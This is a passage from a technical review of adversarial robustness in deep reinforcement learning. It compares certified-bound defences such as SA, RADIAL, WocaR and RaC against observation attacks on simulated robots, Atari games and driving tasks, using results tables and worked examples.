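| RADIAL with SA | 5,272 / 4,614 | 2,877 / 1,054 | 4,588 / 3,977 |
| WocaR | 5,666 / −89 | 3,317 / 596 | 6,403 / 185 |
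| WocaR with SA | 4,786 / 4,397 | 3,147 / 1,151 | 4,799 / 4,444 |

Adding SA to RADIAL or WocaR raised the return under all three kinds of attack on all three robots. The effect was largest on Walker2d, where the robot scored only a few hundred points with SA or RADIAL alone but 3,977 with both. The row for WocaR alone omits the weighted SA penalty that Liang and colleagues included in their published method.

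There was no comparable gain on Hopper. The highest worst-case score any method in the study achieved there was 1,487, although the policies earned between 2,276 and 3,555 points when not attacked. The SA penalty did slightly better alone than it did combined with RADIAL.

Three features of the test probably make the policies look better than typical ones. The researchers picked agents with a high nominal return from a large set of training runs, discarded those that did badly against 40 RS attackers, ran the full test on the rest and reported the best. They also used the interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the episodes, so a robot can fall in one episode out of five without lowering its score. Finally, the policy networks were small, with two layers of 64 units, and the penalties may work less well on the larger networks that process images, where the bounds are looser.

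### Adjusting the weight during training

Researchers normally choose a penalty's weight by training many agents with different weights and keeping the best. For SA, Andam and colleagues searched weights from 0.001 to 0.1. They also propose RaC ("robustness as a constraint"), which adjusts the weight during training.

In RaC, the user sets a tolerated loss instead of a penalty weight. The tolerated loss is Δ = η|J|, where J is the current policy's return and η is a fraction such as 20 per cent. Training maximises the return while requiring that an attack reduce it by no more than Δ. Nobody can compute the true loss, so RaC replaces it with C, an estimate of one of the upper limits above. RaC-SA uses the SA limit, and RaC-RADIAL uses the RADIAL limit with its SA term.

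After each batch of play, the weight λ changes according to

λ ← max{0, λ + ν(C − Δ)},

where ν is a small step size. Suppose the return is 200 and η is 20 per cent, so Δ is 40. With ν = 0.001, an estimate of C = 100 raises the weight by 0.06, and an estimate of 30 lowers it by 0.01. Ordinary regularised training is the special case in which λ never changes.

RaC keeps the large theoretical constants that earlier methods avoided, but it rescales the gradient of C to the same length as the gradient of the return before multiplying it by λ, so λ = 0.5 makes the push towards robustness half as strong as the push towards return. RaC also leaves out of C the terms for how far the policy moves in one update, and relies on PPO's clip to keep that movement small. The loss can therefore exceed Δ even when the estimate satisfies the condition.

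A third version, RaC-Mono, has no tolerance. It requires the worst-case return not to fall from one update to the next. The results for all three, again without an attack and under the most damaging one, were:

| Training | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| RaC-SA | 4,983 / 4,802 | 2,276 / 1,074 | 5,763 / 3,866 |
| RaC-RADIAL | 5,903 / 3,728 | 2,617 / 1,487 | 5,585 / 4,644 |
| RaC-Mono | 5,335 / 4,670 | 2,782 / 1,157 | 4,434 / 1,603 |

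A RaC method had the best worst-case score on each robot. On Walker2d, RaC-SA kept nearly all of SA's nominal return and raised the return under attack from 401 to 3,866. But RaC did worse than its base method in two cases. RaC-RADIAL scored 300 points less than RADIAL on HalfCheetah, and RaC-SA scored 55 points less than SA on Hopper. RaC-RADIAL contains the SA term, so the fairer comparison is with RADIAL plus SA, and RaC-RADIAL scored 886 points less than that on HalfCheetah. RaC-Mono beat WocaR alone on every robot, but on Walker2d it scored far less than WocaR with SA, which reached 4,444.

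The choice of tolerance had a large and irregular effect. These are the returns under the RS attack:

| Robot and training | η = 10% | η = 20% | η = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, RaC-SA | 4,476 | 4,435 | 4,802 |
| HalfCheetah, RaC-RADIAL | 888 | 4,680 | 3,769 |
| Hopper, RaC-SA | 1,057 | 1,226 | 610 |
| Hopper, RaC-RADIAL | 1,396 | 1,526 | 1,151 |
| Walker2d, RaC-SA | 4,858 | 4,564 | 1,679 |
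| Walker2d, RaC-RADIAL | 4,849 | 4,783 | 3,599 |

Andam and colleagues recommend a tolerance of 20 per cent as the most consistent setting. Their main results, however, use whichever tolerance worked best for each method and robot, such as 50 per cent for RaC-SA on HalfCheetah and 10 per cent for both methods on Walker2d. So RaC still needs tuning, though the tolerance is easier to interpret.

The tolerance does not control the actual loss. With a tolerance of 10 per cent on Walker2d, the most damaging attack reduced RaC-SA's return by 33 per cent. With a tolerance of 50 per cent on HalfCheetah, the most damaging attack reduced it by 4 per cent.

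This is probably because the limit is loose. With γ = 0.99 and a tolerance of 20 per cent, the SA limit satisfies the condition only if the average total variation distance is below 0.001. RaC computes that distance from the KL divergence, which would have to be below 0.000002, whereas the best certified limit Zhang and colleagues reached with SA-PPO was about 0.1. If training almost never satisfies the condition, λ keeps rising until it reaches a cap, which the researchers also tuned over values from 0.05 to 1. RaC would then act much like a fixed weight that builds up over time. That could also be why it works without the gradual increase in ε that the other methods use.

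The extra training time is small. RaC-SA took 2.5 hours, about 19 minutes longer than SA, and RaC-RADIAL took 3.0 hours, about 29 minutes longer than RADIAL with SA.

### The price in nominal return

How heavily to weight robustness depends partly on how much it lowers the return when nobody attacks. In *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025), Li, Lv and colleagues measured this loss on four robots. They trained 17 agents with each method and reported the median one. Besides SA and RADIAL, they tested worst-case training, in which the agent maximises its return against the strongest attacker it can find, and BAR, their own milder version of it. The table gives the return without an attack and the lowest return under any of six attacks, including SA-RL and PA-AD.

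| Robot | PPO | Worst-case training | SA | RADIAL | BAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081 / 79 | 2,101 / 1,001 | 3,518 / 1,286 | 3,254 / 993 | 3,684 / 1,340 |
| Walker2d | 4,662 / 336 | 2,095 / 1,270 | 4,875 / 997 | 2,531 / 426 | 4,732 / 2,699 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,048 / −213 | 1,412 / 1,079 | 4,780 / 1,443 | 4,739 / 1,327 | 4,837 / 3,181 |
| Ant | 5,381 / −3,107 | 1,709 / 1,648 | 5,367 / 2,355 | 4,358 / 2,364 | 5,024 / 2,825 |

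Worst-case training reduced the nominal return by 32 to 72 per cent. The SA penalty reduced it by at most 5 per cent and raised it on two of the four robots. Under attack, the SA penalty also did better than worst-case training on three of the four. RADIAL lost more nominal return than the SA penalty, with a 46 per cent drop on Walker2d. The loss therefore depends heavily on the method, and a well-tuned penalty can keep it small.

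These medians agree with Andam and colleagues' results on Walker2d, where SA and RADIAL again lost most of their return, and on Hopper, where no method kept more than 1,500 points. The results differ on HalfCheetah, where RADIAL lost 72 per cent of its return here but less than 1 per cent in Andam and colleagues' test. They reported the best agent they found, whereas the medians describe a typical one, so the difference may be due largely to variation between training runs.

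Whether robustness is worth a given loss of return in unattacked episodes depends on how often attacks happen. Suppose the aim is the highest average return, and a share p of episodes are attacked in the worst way tested. In Li and colleagues' results, worst-case training beats ordinary PPO only if p is above 44 per cent on Ant and above 74 per cent on HalfCheetah. For SA on HalfCheetah, the threshold is 14 per cent. In Andam and colleagues' results for Walker2d, RADIAL with SA beats SA alone once p exceeds 30 per cent. If one bad episode means a crash, the average is the wrong measure, and a heavier weight makes sense at a much lower p.

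Li and colleagues attribute the loss in return from worst-case training to the difficulty of finding a good policy. Gradient-based training improves a policy in small steps and stops at a *stationary* policy, one that no small change improves. It may get stuck at a poor but robust policy because every path to a good and robust one passes through fragile policies, which score very low against the strongest attacker. In a task with only two states and two actions, training got stuck at a low-return policy from about a third of the starting policies.

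BAR weakens the attacker during training. Its attacker uses the same search as the SA penalty, changing the action probabilities as much as possible whether or not the change does harm. The agent learns to earn reward under that attack, and training also includes the ordinary PPO objective. Compared with worst-case training, the weaker attacker alone raised nominal returns by 75 to 156 per cent and the lowest attacked returns by 4 to 209 per cent. On every robot, the full method's nominal return either exceeded PPO's or came within 7 per cent of it.

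### Whether the best policy can also be the most robust one

Zhang and colleagues' example, a ring of three states, seems to show that an agent must sometimes give up reward to be safe. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error* argues that such conflicts are rare in real tasks. Its first author, Haoran Li, also led the study of the tension between reward and safety.

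The argument rests on a consistency assumption: unlike in the ring, no change within ε turns the true state into one with a different best action. Under this assumption, an attacker can show a false state to a policy that always takes the best action for the state it sees, but that action is also the best one in the true state. The policy therefore earns the same return with or without an attack, and no other policy can earn more in either case.

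Trained DQNs are fragile even if the ordinary goal of training is already the robust policy. The paper attributes this to ordinary training reducing the average error of the Q-values, which can be small even when errors in tiny regions are large. Suppose that states are points on a line from 0 to 1, that ε is 0.01, and that the network picks the wrong action only in fifty intervals, each 0.0001 wide and spaced 0.02 apart. The network is wrong in 0.5 per cent of states, so it plays almost perfectly without an attacker. But practically every state is within ε of one of these intervals, so an attacker can cause a mistake at almost every step.

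Reducing the largest error instead of the average rules this out. Once every Q-value is accurate to within a small δ, the network can pick a wrong action only where two actions are nearly tied. The paper proves for an example task that a small average error can leave almost every state open to attack, while a small maximum error limits the vulnerable states to a strip of width about 2ε around the point where the best action changes.

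The resulting training method, CAR-DQN, minimises a computable substitute for the largest error in the Bellman equation. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (2025) extends the argument to action probabilities and PPO.

The weak point is the assumption that an attack doesn't change the best action. The paper supports it with a proof that exceptions occur only near ties or jumps in the Q-values, and with examples in which PGD and similar attacks change the DQN's action but not the best one. However, a small share of states can account for most of the damage, and an attacker that plans ahead can steer the agent towards them. In the grid of Zhang and colleagues (2021), an attacker misreports the agent's position by one cell, and neighbouring cells next to a trap can need different actions.

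The robot results are still far from the ideal, in which an attack does not reduce the return at all. Under attack, BAR lost 34 per cent of its return on HalfCheetah and 64 per cent on Hopper. Either the assumption fails at these radii or training has not found the policy that should exist in theory. Li and colleagues favour the second explanation. BAR's high nominal returns partly support it, because they show that robustness need not reduce reward much, but they do not show that the remaining loss under attack is avoidable.

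### Sensitivity to other kinds of change

All these results concern changes of at most ε in each component of the observation. Ezgi Korkmaz has argued in several papers that this notion of robustness is too narrow. In *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies* (2021), Korkmaz computed perturbations for ordinary and adversarially trained policies and found that both were vulnerable. The perturbations for the adversarially trained policies had a different Fourier spectrum (a different mix of fine detail and broad patterns), so training had changed which patterns fool the policy.

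*Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (2023) examines changes that come from the game itself and to which policies are highly sensitive. An attacker can find them without knowing anything about the target network. Korkmaz found that agents trained with SA and RADIAL were susceptible to them too. *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites these results as evidence that certified training limits how well policies generalise.

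Korkmaz's results are compatible with Oikarinen and colleagues' finding that RADIAL barely affected scores on unfamiliar ProcGen levels, because a new level changes the layout but keeps the same style of image, whereas Korkmaz's tests alter the image itself. The results are also compatible with the certificates. Dimming the whole screen by a tenth changes a white pixel by about 25 brightness steps, so a certificate for changes of one step does not apply.

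Oikarinen and colleagues suggest changes in contrast and brightness as a next step, because a self-driving car's camera is more likely to encounter these than a separate tiny change to each pixel. Certified bounds can in principle cover them. One would define the allowed images by how much the whole picture darkens, then compute the range of the network's outputs over that set.

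## Why can a successful attack do as much damage as before?

Training with certified bounds makes it harder for an attacker to change a policy's action. Belaire and colleagues accept this, but argue that the performance of such policies still drops sharply when an attack succeeds. In their example, a policy trained with RADIAL had the lowest share of successful attacks of the five policies they compared, but lost the most points. Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham (2024) make the stronger claim in *On Minimizing Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial RL* that a successful attack on a policy trained this way is "still just as effective".

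The stronger version is that the average loss per successful attack is the same with the penalty as without it. Even if that is right, the penalty still reduces total damage because fewer attacks succeed. To see how much it helps, one has to separate how often attacks succeed from the loss each success causes.

### Splitting the lost return

Zhang and colleagues point out that an attacker with a fixed rule and the policy under attack can be treated as one combined policy, because together they turn each true state into an action. The lost return is then the difference in return between the original policy and the combined one. The performance difference lemma gives this difference exactly. Sham Kakade and John Langford published the lemma in 2002, and Andam and colleagues use it in their proofs.

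The proof is short. Let V(s) be the value of a state when nobody attacks. For each step of an attacked episode, compute

r + γV(s′) − V(s),

where r is the reward, s the true state and s′ the next one. Multiply the result for step t by γᵗ and add up the steps. Each V cancels against the same V in the next step, except for the value of the starting state, so the sum is the attacked return minus the return the agent could have expected without an attack. On average, the expression for one step equals Q(s, a) − V(s), the advantage of the action taken. If the policy is deterministic, its own action has an advantage of zero, so only the steps with a changed action count:

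lost return = sum over steps t of γᵗ × Pₜ × ℓₜ.

Pₜ is the probability that the attack changes the action at step t. ℓₜ is the average value lost when it does, measured as V(s) − Q(s, a). In the Pong rally described earlier, one changed action when the ball is about to arrive loses 1.7 points, as much as 170 changed actions when the ball is far away.

The SA-DQN penalty acts on Pₜ. It does not depend on how much damage a changed action does, so there is no particular reason to expect the mistakes of a policy trained with it to be minor.

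"Just as effective" is roughly right for a given mistake in a given state. The wrong move next to a trap loses the agent as many points as before, unless training has also changed how it plays afterwards. But the average loss per successful attack also depends on which mistakes remain possible. Suppose an attacker can change the action in ten states of an episode, and nine of these changes lose the agent 1 point each while the tenth loses it 91, for an average of 10. If training secures the nine 1-point states, the number of successes falls by 90 per cent, but the average loss rises to 91 and the total only falls from 100 to 91. If training secures the 91-point state and eight of the others, the number of successes falls by the same 90 per cent and the total falls to 1.

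### Two routes home

Liang and colleagues describe two routes home, a narrow one that passes close to a bomb and a wide one. We can use invented numbers for these routes to illustrate what the penalty can and cannot do. Both routes take 20 steps, and rewards are not discounted. The narrow route gives a reward of 10 when the agent sets out, but a single wrong action subtracts 100 and ends the episode. The wide route gives a reward of 9, and each wrong action subtracts 1. Suppose that an attack changes the action with the same probability at every step, and that training with a penalty cuts this probability from 0.2 to 0.01.

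| Route | Probability of a changed action per step | Episodes with at least one change | Average return | Return after exactly one change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0.2 | 98.8% | −88.8 | −90 |
| Narrow | 0.01 | 18.2% | −8.2 | −90 |
| Wide | 0.2 | 98.8% | 5.0 | 8 |
| Wide | 0.01 | 18.2% | 8.8 | 8 |

On the narrow route, the penalty raises the average return by about 80 points, which is a large benefit. But when an attack still succeeds, the agent's return is −90, exactly as before. The average of −8.2 combines many episodes in which the agent walks home undamaged with a smaller number in which an attack succeeds.

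The damage on the narrow route also falls by less than the success rate. The probability of a successful attack at each step is 20 times smaller, but the average loss only falls from 98.8 to 18.2, because the first mistake ends the episode. At a probability of 0.2, the episode had usually ended before later attacks could add to the loss.

Switching to the wide route improves this agent's return under attack more than the penalty does. The wide route without the penalty has an average return of 5 under attack, against −8.2 for the narrow route with it. The narrow route is better under attack only if the probability of a changed action is below about 0.0005 per step. Ordinary training would still choose the narrow route, because its return without an attacker is 10, against 9 for the wide route. The penalty does not change this choice because it is not part of the reward.

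### Why a low success rate can mislead

The example treats each attack as succeeding at random with a fixed probability. This fits random sensor noise, which isn't timed to do harm, and halving how often noise changes the action does roughly halve the damage when such changes are rare. For a deliberate attacker facing a fixed deterministic policy, however, success depends on the state, because an observation within ε of the current state that changes the action either exists or doesn't. A success rate of 1 per cent then means that about one in a hundred attempts were made in a state where the attack worked.

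An attacker can search for vulnerable states. Suppose that exactly one of the 20 steps on the narrow route is vulnerable. An attacker who picks a step at random succeeds 5 per cent of the time, and the agent's average return is 5. An attacker who knows the network's weights can run PGD at each step and alter the observation only when PGD finds an attack that works. The agent's return is then −90 every time.

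The measured success rate also depends on how many of the attacker's attempts have no chance of success. If only the last of 20 steps is vulnerable, an attacker who perturbs every observation has a success rate of 5 per cent, while one who perturbs only the last has a rate of 100 per cent. The policy and the damage are the same in both cases. A low success rate may therefore result from wasted attempts as well as from a robust policy.

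An attacker that waits for a vulnerable state is more likely to get one in a longer episode. If one state in a hundred is vulnerable, and these states are scattered at random, an episode of 20 steps has an 18 per cent chance of containing at least one, and an episode of 500 steps has a more than 99 per cent chance. An attacker that plans ahead does not have to wait, since it can use minor mistakes to steer the agent towards a state where a serious one is possible.

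Belaire and colleagues tested policies against two attacks that interfere only at selected moments, the strategically timed attack and the Critical Point attack. The second simulates possible futures to find the most harmful moment. As these attacks became stronger or more frequent, the policies trained with penalties performed worse and worse, while CARRL, which picks the action with the best guaranteed value, kept some of its robustness.

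### What the motorway results show

The most direct evidence comes from an example set of strategically timed attacks on the straight motorway in the Highway simulations. Belaire and colleagues recorded how often the attempts changed the policy's action and what the policy scored. They state that every policy earns about 22 points when nobody attacks. The three RAD policies come from their own training methods, which aim to reduce regret. The last two columns are calculated from the other figures.

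| Policy | Attempts | Share that changed the action | Score | Changed actions | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RADIAL | 6 | 5% | 4.16 | 0.3 | 17.8 |
| WocaR | 6 | 12% | 6.63 | 0.7 | 15.4 |
| RAD-DRN | 6 | 40% | 9.9 | 2.4 | 12.1 |
| RAD-PPO | 7 | 10% | 18 | 0.7 | 4.0 |
| RAD-CHT | 8 | 60% | 20.1 | 4.8 | 1.9 |

RADIAL lost about nine times as many points as RAD-CHT, although the attacks changed its action far less often. WocaR and RAD-PPO are easier to compare because the attacks changed about the same number of actions for both. WocaR lost 15.4 points, while RAD-PPO lost 4. If the figures are right, a changed action can do much more damage to one policy than to another, so the success rate is a poor measure of the damage.

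The figures are hard to reconcile, however. If they describe a typical episode, RADIAL's action changed only 0.3 times per episode, so at least 70 per cent of its episodes contained no change. Those episodes should have scored about 22, and the remaining 30 per cent would have to average about −37 to bring the overall average down to 4.16. If the six attempts were instead the whole sample, the success rate could not be 5 per cent, because one success in six is 17 per cent. The columns may cover different sets of episodes, or the attacks may have done harm in a way the success rate does not measure.

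The comparison also lacks an ordinary policy trained without any defence, which is the baseline needed to claim that a successful attack does as much damage as before. The five policies in the table differ in their training algorithms as well as their defences. The claim is about episodes in which at least one attack succeeded, but the paper doesn't give the scores for those episodes. The attack also strikes when the policy has a strong preference, so its few successes are likely to do a lot of damage.

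The larger tests do include an undefended DQN. Here the attacker is itself a Q-learning agent, trained separately against each policy. It may interfere at every step while it learns, but only at every second step in the test. Belaire and colleagues report these average scores without and with the attack:

| Road | DQN | Points lost | RADIAL | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight motorway | 24.91 / 3.68 | 21.2 | 28.55 / 2.42 | 26.1 |
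| Merge | 14.83 / 6.97 | 7.9 | 14.86 / 11.29 | 3.6 |
| Roundabout | 9.55 / 8.97 | 0.6 | 10.29 / 5.33 | 5.0 |
| Intersection | 9.9 / 1.31 | 8.6 | 10.0 / 2.4 | 7.6 |

On the straight motorway, RADIAL's score fell from 28.55 to 2.42 under attack, a larger drop than the undefended DQN's. RADIAL also lost more than the DQN on the roundabout, but it lost slightly less at the intersection and less than half as much at the merge. The DQN's motorway scores varied widely, with a standard deviation of 20 without an attack and 35 with one, so its average there is an unreliable baseline.

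Several details limit what one can conclude. The attacker's radius was about 20 per cent larger than the one used in training, so a policy certified at its training radius could still have had no guarantee in this test. The paper doesn't report how often this attacker changed the action, so the drop on the motorway could come from a few serious mistakes or many minor ones. The paper also gives RADIAL's unattacked score on this road as 28.55, although it describes all the policies in the smaller comparison as reaching about 22.

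It is also unclear which attack produced RADIAL's scores of 2.42 on the motorway and 11.29 on the merge. In their later paper, Belaire and colleagues reprint these scores with the same standard deviations, but list them under MAD, a short-sighted attack, instead of the learned attack. The two papers also give identical scores for the PGD attack at different radii. At least one set of labels appears to be wrong, so it is unclear whether the motorway result shows a weakness against attackers that plan ahead.

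The first paper's results on Atari games suggest the opposite. Its learned attacker shifts the whole picture up or down by several pixels, which can change individual pixel values by far more than any ε used in training.

| Game | DQN, no attack / learned attack | RADIAL, no attack / learned attack |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 / −21 | 21 / 11 |
| Freeway | 33.9 / 0 | 33.2 / 29.0 |
| BankHeist | 1,325 / 0 | 1,349 / 997 |
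| RoadRunner | 43,380 / 1,193 | 44,501 / 23,119 |

RADIAL's loss was between 12 and 51 per cent of the DQN's. These figures measure total damage, so they don't show how much damage each successful attack did, but they do show that these penalties don't generally leave an agent as exposed as before.

### Two collapses

Zhang and colleagues' SA-DQN policy for Pong also suffered severe damage. Every action was certified at ε = 1/255, but in tests by Oikarinen and colleagues the policy scored −19.75 under a PGD attack at 5/255. An undefended DQN scored −20.85 at that radius, so little protection remained.

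This collapse doesn't show that each successful attack did a lot of damage. At 5/255 the attack may have changed the action at nearly every step, in which case the defence failed because attacks often succeeded again. The experiment measured only the score, which is consistent with either explanation.

RoadRunner is more revealing because the doubt arises at the radius used in training, ε = 1/255. At that radius, the SA-DQN policy had certificates for 60.2 per cent of its actions, while an ordinary DQN had none. Yet both had a Greedy Worst-Case Reward of 0, the score when the agent always takes the worst-looking action that the bounds do not rule out. By this estimate, the certificates guaranteed none of the score.

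An actual attack, PGD at the same radius, did much less harm, reducing the policy's score only from 45,870 to 44,300. PGD does not plan ahead, so a stronger attack might do more, but the estimate of 0 may be too pessimistic because the bounds may be loose. The true worst case could lie anywhere between 0 and 44,300.

Missing certificates matter more in some tasks than in others. An A3C policy trained with RADIAL on Pong had certificates for 75.5 per cent of its actions, not many more than the SA-DQN policy on RoadRunner, but its Greedy Worst-Case Reward was 21. In Pong, a policy can often recover from a single wrong move.

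### When no attack can succeed

One reply to Belaire and colleagues is that training should aim to leave no successful attacks. If every action in an episode is certified, Pₜ is zero at every step, and it no longer matters how much damage a mistake would do. Zhang and colleagues certified every action in their tested episodes of Pong and Freeway at ε = 1/255, so the objection does not apply to those episodes within that radius.

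Belaire and colleagues argue that the policy can't be made to act consistently on all similar observations because the observation space has too many dimensions. The number of dimensions cannot be the whole explanation, since the fully certified Pong policy has 28,224 inputs. The distance between real states also matters. Two states in which the policy takes different actions can both be certified only if they are more than 2ε apart, because otherwise some false observation lies within ε of both. Pong easily meets this condition, because moving the white ball by one pixel changes the brightness of some pixels by far more than two steps out of 255.

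On a motorway, the distance to the car ahead varies continuously. If the policy brakes at short distances and keeps its speed at long ones, it must switch somewhere, and real states lie arbitrarily close to the switch on both sides. Training cannot certify all of them. A particular drive may avoid the switch, but an attacker who can wait will probably find a state near it.

How much harm such an attack does depends on how quickly the Q-values change with the observation. For example, braking at 20.1 metres when the ideal distance is 20.0 makes little difference. Suppose the network's Q-values are accurate and shifting the observation by ε changes each of them by at most 0.5. The attacked agent picks the best action for the false observation. In the true state, that action is worth at most 0.5 less than it seemed, and any alternative at most 0.5 more, so the agent loses at most 1 point by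 choosing it.

This can go wrong in two ways. The network may switch actions in the wrong place, where one of them is already clearly bad. Or the true values may drop abruptly, as they do beside the bomb, where a small difference in position separates safety from a loss of 100. Making the network less sensitive does not remove that drop, so an agent that keeps to the narrow route still loses 100 if it makes a mistake.

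If a DQN's values are accurate, there is some reason to expect the most damaging mistakes to disappear first. An attacker has to close the gap between two Q-values to change the action, and the gap is widest where the wrong action loses the most return. The last states to be certified would then be those where two actions are nearly tied and a mistake hardly matters. This would explain how Zhang and colleagues' RoadRunner policy could have more than half its actions uncertified and lose no measurable score under PGD. However, an attacker that plans ahead can still exploit these near-ties.

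### When the penalty also limits the loss

The objection applies less clearly to RADIAL than to SA-DQN, because RADIAL weights each overlap between two actions by the difference in their Q-values. In the earlier example with nine minor mistakes and one serious one, RADIAL would penalise the serious one most. If this works as intended, the average loss per successful attack should fall along with the success rate.

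It's therefore awkward that the clearest example of rare but damaging attacks comes from a RADIAL policy. One possible reason is that RADIAL trains on the states that an unattacked agent visits. The performance difference lemma uses the same quantity as RADIAL's weight, the value lost if no further attack follows, but averages it over the states that the attacked agent visits. Suppose that a first changed action loses 0.05 and puts the agent at the edge of a trap, where a second loses 1. The lemma counts both losses, but the agent may never have reached the edge of the trap in training, so the penalty couldn't have protected its action there.

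Measuring the loss in the states a policy reaches under attack would require attacked episodes, which these methods avoid because collecting them takes a lot of computation. The second term in Andam and colleagues' theorem for RADIAL accounts for these states, but it counts changes of action without regard to how much damage each one does.

The objection is weaker still for continuous actions, because the penalties in SA-PPO and SA-DDPG reduce how far the action moves, not how often it changes. They therefore act directly on the value lost per changed action. If the policy's action is the best one available and the value falls off smoothly around it, a deviation half as large loses about a quarter as much value.

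Suppose the agent on the narrow route steers freely and sets off the bomb if it strays more than 0.3 metres from the centre of the path. An attack could originally push it 0.5 metres sideways in one step, but training reduces this to 0.05 metres. A single push no longer sets off the bomb, but seven in the same direction still can if the false observations keep the agent from correcting its course. This may be why the SA-DDPG policy on Hopper lost more than 60 per cent of its return even though attacks could barely change its actions.

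Results from the later paper by Belaire and colleagues support the view that these penalties can limit the loss itself. They trained PA-AD attackers for 500 episodes against each policy and measured the following returns without and with the attack:

| Robot | PPO | Points lost | RADIAL | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5,794 / −388 | 6,182 | 4,724 / 3,441 | 1,283 |
| Walker2d | 5,002 / 427 | 4,575 | 5,251 / 3,703 | 1,548 |
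| Hopper | 4,128 / 167 | 3,961 | 3,737 / 2,288 | 1,449 |
| Ant | 5,620 / −121 | 5,741 | 5,841 / 2,567 | 3,274 |

RADIAL reduced the loss by between 43 and 79 per cent. Nearly every perturbation changes a robot's action, so most of the reduction for these policies must come from successful attacks doing less damage than before, rather than from fewer changes in action.

The size of the benefit is less certain because it depends on how good the attackers were. In the much larger test by Andam and colleagues, a RADIAL policy on Walker2d lost 83 per cent of its return, compared with 29 per cent here. The two RADIAL policies came from different training runs, so the attackers may not account for the whole difference. But even when a penalty shrinks each deviation, an attacker can still do damage by combining many small ones, and 500 episodes may be too few for it to learn how.

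## Can certified bounds be used to limit the damage as well?

The penalties described so far use certified bounds to make the policy's action harder to change. The same bounds also show which actions an attacker could still cause, so training can steer the agent away from states where those actions would be disastrous. Liang and colleagues built WocaR-RL (worst-case-aware robust reinforcement learning) on this idea. It estimates the return the agent would get if every later observation were open to attack, and trains the policy towards actions for which that return is high. It also includes the SA penalty, weighted more heavily in states where a mistake would do more damage.

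### The actions an attacker can force

After training, a WocaR policy is deterministic, so it picks one action for each observation. In state s, an attacker can force only actions in F(s), the set of actions the policy picks for some observation within ε of s. Finding F(s) exactly is impractical for a neural network, so WocaR uses certified bounds to compute a set F̂(s) that contains every action in F(s) and perhaps some that no attacker could force.

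For a DQN, an action belongs to F̂(s) if its upper bound is above the lower bound of every other action. Greedy Worst-Case Reward uses essentially the same test. In the earlier two-action network, with s = 1 and ε = 0.1, the policy picks A for every allowed observation, so F(s) contains only A. But B's interval, 0.3 to 0.7, overlaps A's, 0.5 to 1.5, so F̂(s) contains both actions.

For a robot, F̂(s) is a box in which each component of the action can lie anywhere between its certified limits. The box usually includes actions that no single false observation could produce, because the limits for different joints may come from different observations.

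### Valuing an action as if the attacks continue

Let Q̃(s, a) be the expected return if the agent takes action a now and the strongest attacker interferes at every later step. The worst-attack Bellman operator updates an estimate of this value by the rule

Q̃(s, a) ← average over s′ of [R(s, a, s′) + γ × min over a′ in F(s′) of Q̃(s′, a′)].

An ordinary DQN update uses the highest Q-value in the next state, while this one uses the lowest among the actions an attacker could force there. Suppose an action earns a reward of 1, γ is 0.9, and an attacker could force either of two actions in the next state, worth 8 and −20. The new estimate is 1 + 0.9 × (−20) = −17. If the attacker could force only the action worth 8, the estimate would be 1 + 0.9 × 8 = 8.2.

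Repeating the update lowers the value of earlier actions that lead to states where an attack could do damage. If an attacker can force the action worth −17 in some state, an action that leads to that state with a reward of 1 is worth at most 1 + 0.9 × (−17) = −14.3. RADIAL's weight does not account for this danger from later states.

Liang and colleagues prove that each update multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so the estimates converge to the true worst-attack values. The rule also takes less computation than the earlier Bellman equation for the worst-case return, which requires a search over all false observations. An Atari game has at most 18 actions, and once the bounds have produced the set, the program only needs to compare the values of the actions in it.

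In practice, F̂ replaces F. Adding actions to a set can lower the minimum over that set but never raise it, so the exact solution with F̂ is a lower bound on the true worst-attack value. This lower bound can be very pessimistic. If the action worth −20 is in F̂ only because the certified bounds are loose, the lower bound is −17, although the true value is 8.2.

This guarantee applies to the exact solution, but WocaR trains a neural network, the worst-attack critic, to approximate it. The critic learns from steps the agent has already taken, so WocaR needs neither a separate attacker nor extra episodes. However, the agent took those steps without interference and may rarely have visited the states an attacker would lead it to. The critic's estimates for those states can be too high or too low.

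Continuous actions add another source of error. The program searches the box for the worst action with 50 steps of gradient descent, and if it misses that action, the estimate is too high. The bounds themselves may also not be certified in the robot experiments. Liang and colleagues' algorithm computes them with IBP, but according to their implementation notes, they used PGD for the policy network. PGD is a search and can miss actions an attacker could force. If it does, even an exact solution would not be a lower bound.

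The critic therefore guides training but provides no certificate. Liang and colleagues checked it on Walker2d and Ant by attacking the policies throughout training. The critic's estimates rose with the actual return under the strongest attack, but on a different scale, because the training algorithm rescales rewards.

### Turning the estimate into a policy

WocaR-PPO replaces the advantage A in PPO's objective with A + κ·Q̃, where Q̃ is the worst-attack value and κ is its weight. An action therefore becomes more likely if it has worked well so far and would still work well under continued attack. Liang and colleagues raised κ from zero to 0.8 during training on three of the robots, and to 0.5 on Ant.

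This can change which route the agent takes. In the earlier example of two routes home, the narrow route past the bomb is worth 10 without an attack and the wide route is worth 9. If an attacker can force a wrong action at any step, the routes' worst-attack values are −90 and −11. Adding κ times the worst-attack value to the ordinary value makes the wide route better for any κ above about 0.013.

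WocaR-DQN uses three networks: an ordinary Q-network, the worst-attack critic and a robust Q-network that chooses the actions. It trains the robust network towards a mixture of the other two networks' values for the next state, weighted equally by the end of training.

The SA penalty then makes the policy harder to disturb. WocaR multiplies the penalty in each state by a state importance weight,

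w(s) = highest Q-value in s − lowest Q-value in s.

In the Pong rally from the first section, the weight is 1.7 when the ball is about to arrive and 0.01 when it is far away, so the same sensitivity to false observations is penalised 170 times as heavily in the urgent state. Liang and colleagues computed the weight for many states of a trained Pong agent, and the state with the highest weight had the ball close to the agent's paddle.

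The weight identifies states where some mistake is harmful, but not which mistake. In the earlier example with actions A, B and C, the weight is 0.5 because of B, but it multiplies an SA-DQN penalty that counts only C, the nearly harmless mistake. RADIAL avoids this by giving each pair of actions its own weight.

PPO has no ordinary Q-network, so WocaR-PPO sets the weight to V(s) minus the lowest worst-attack value of any action. This weight can be large even where the choice of action hardly matters. For example, if V(s) is 10 and every action has a worst-attack value of −20, the weight is 30.

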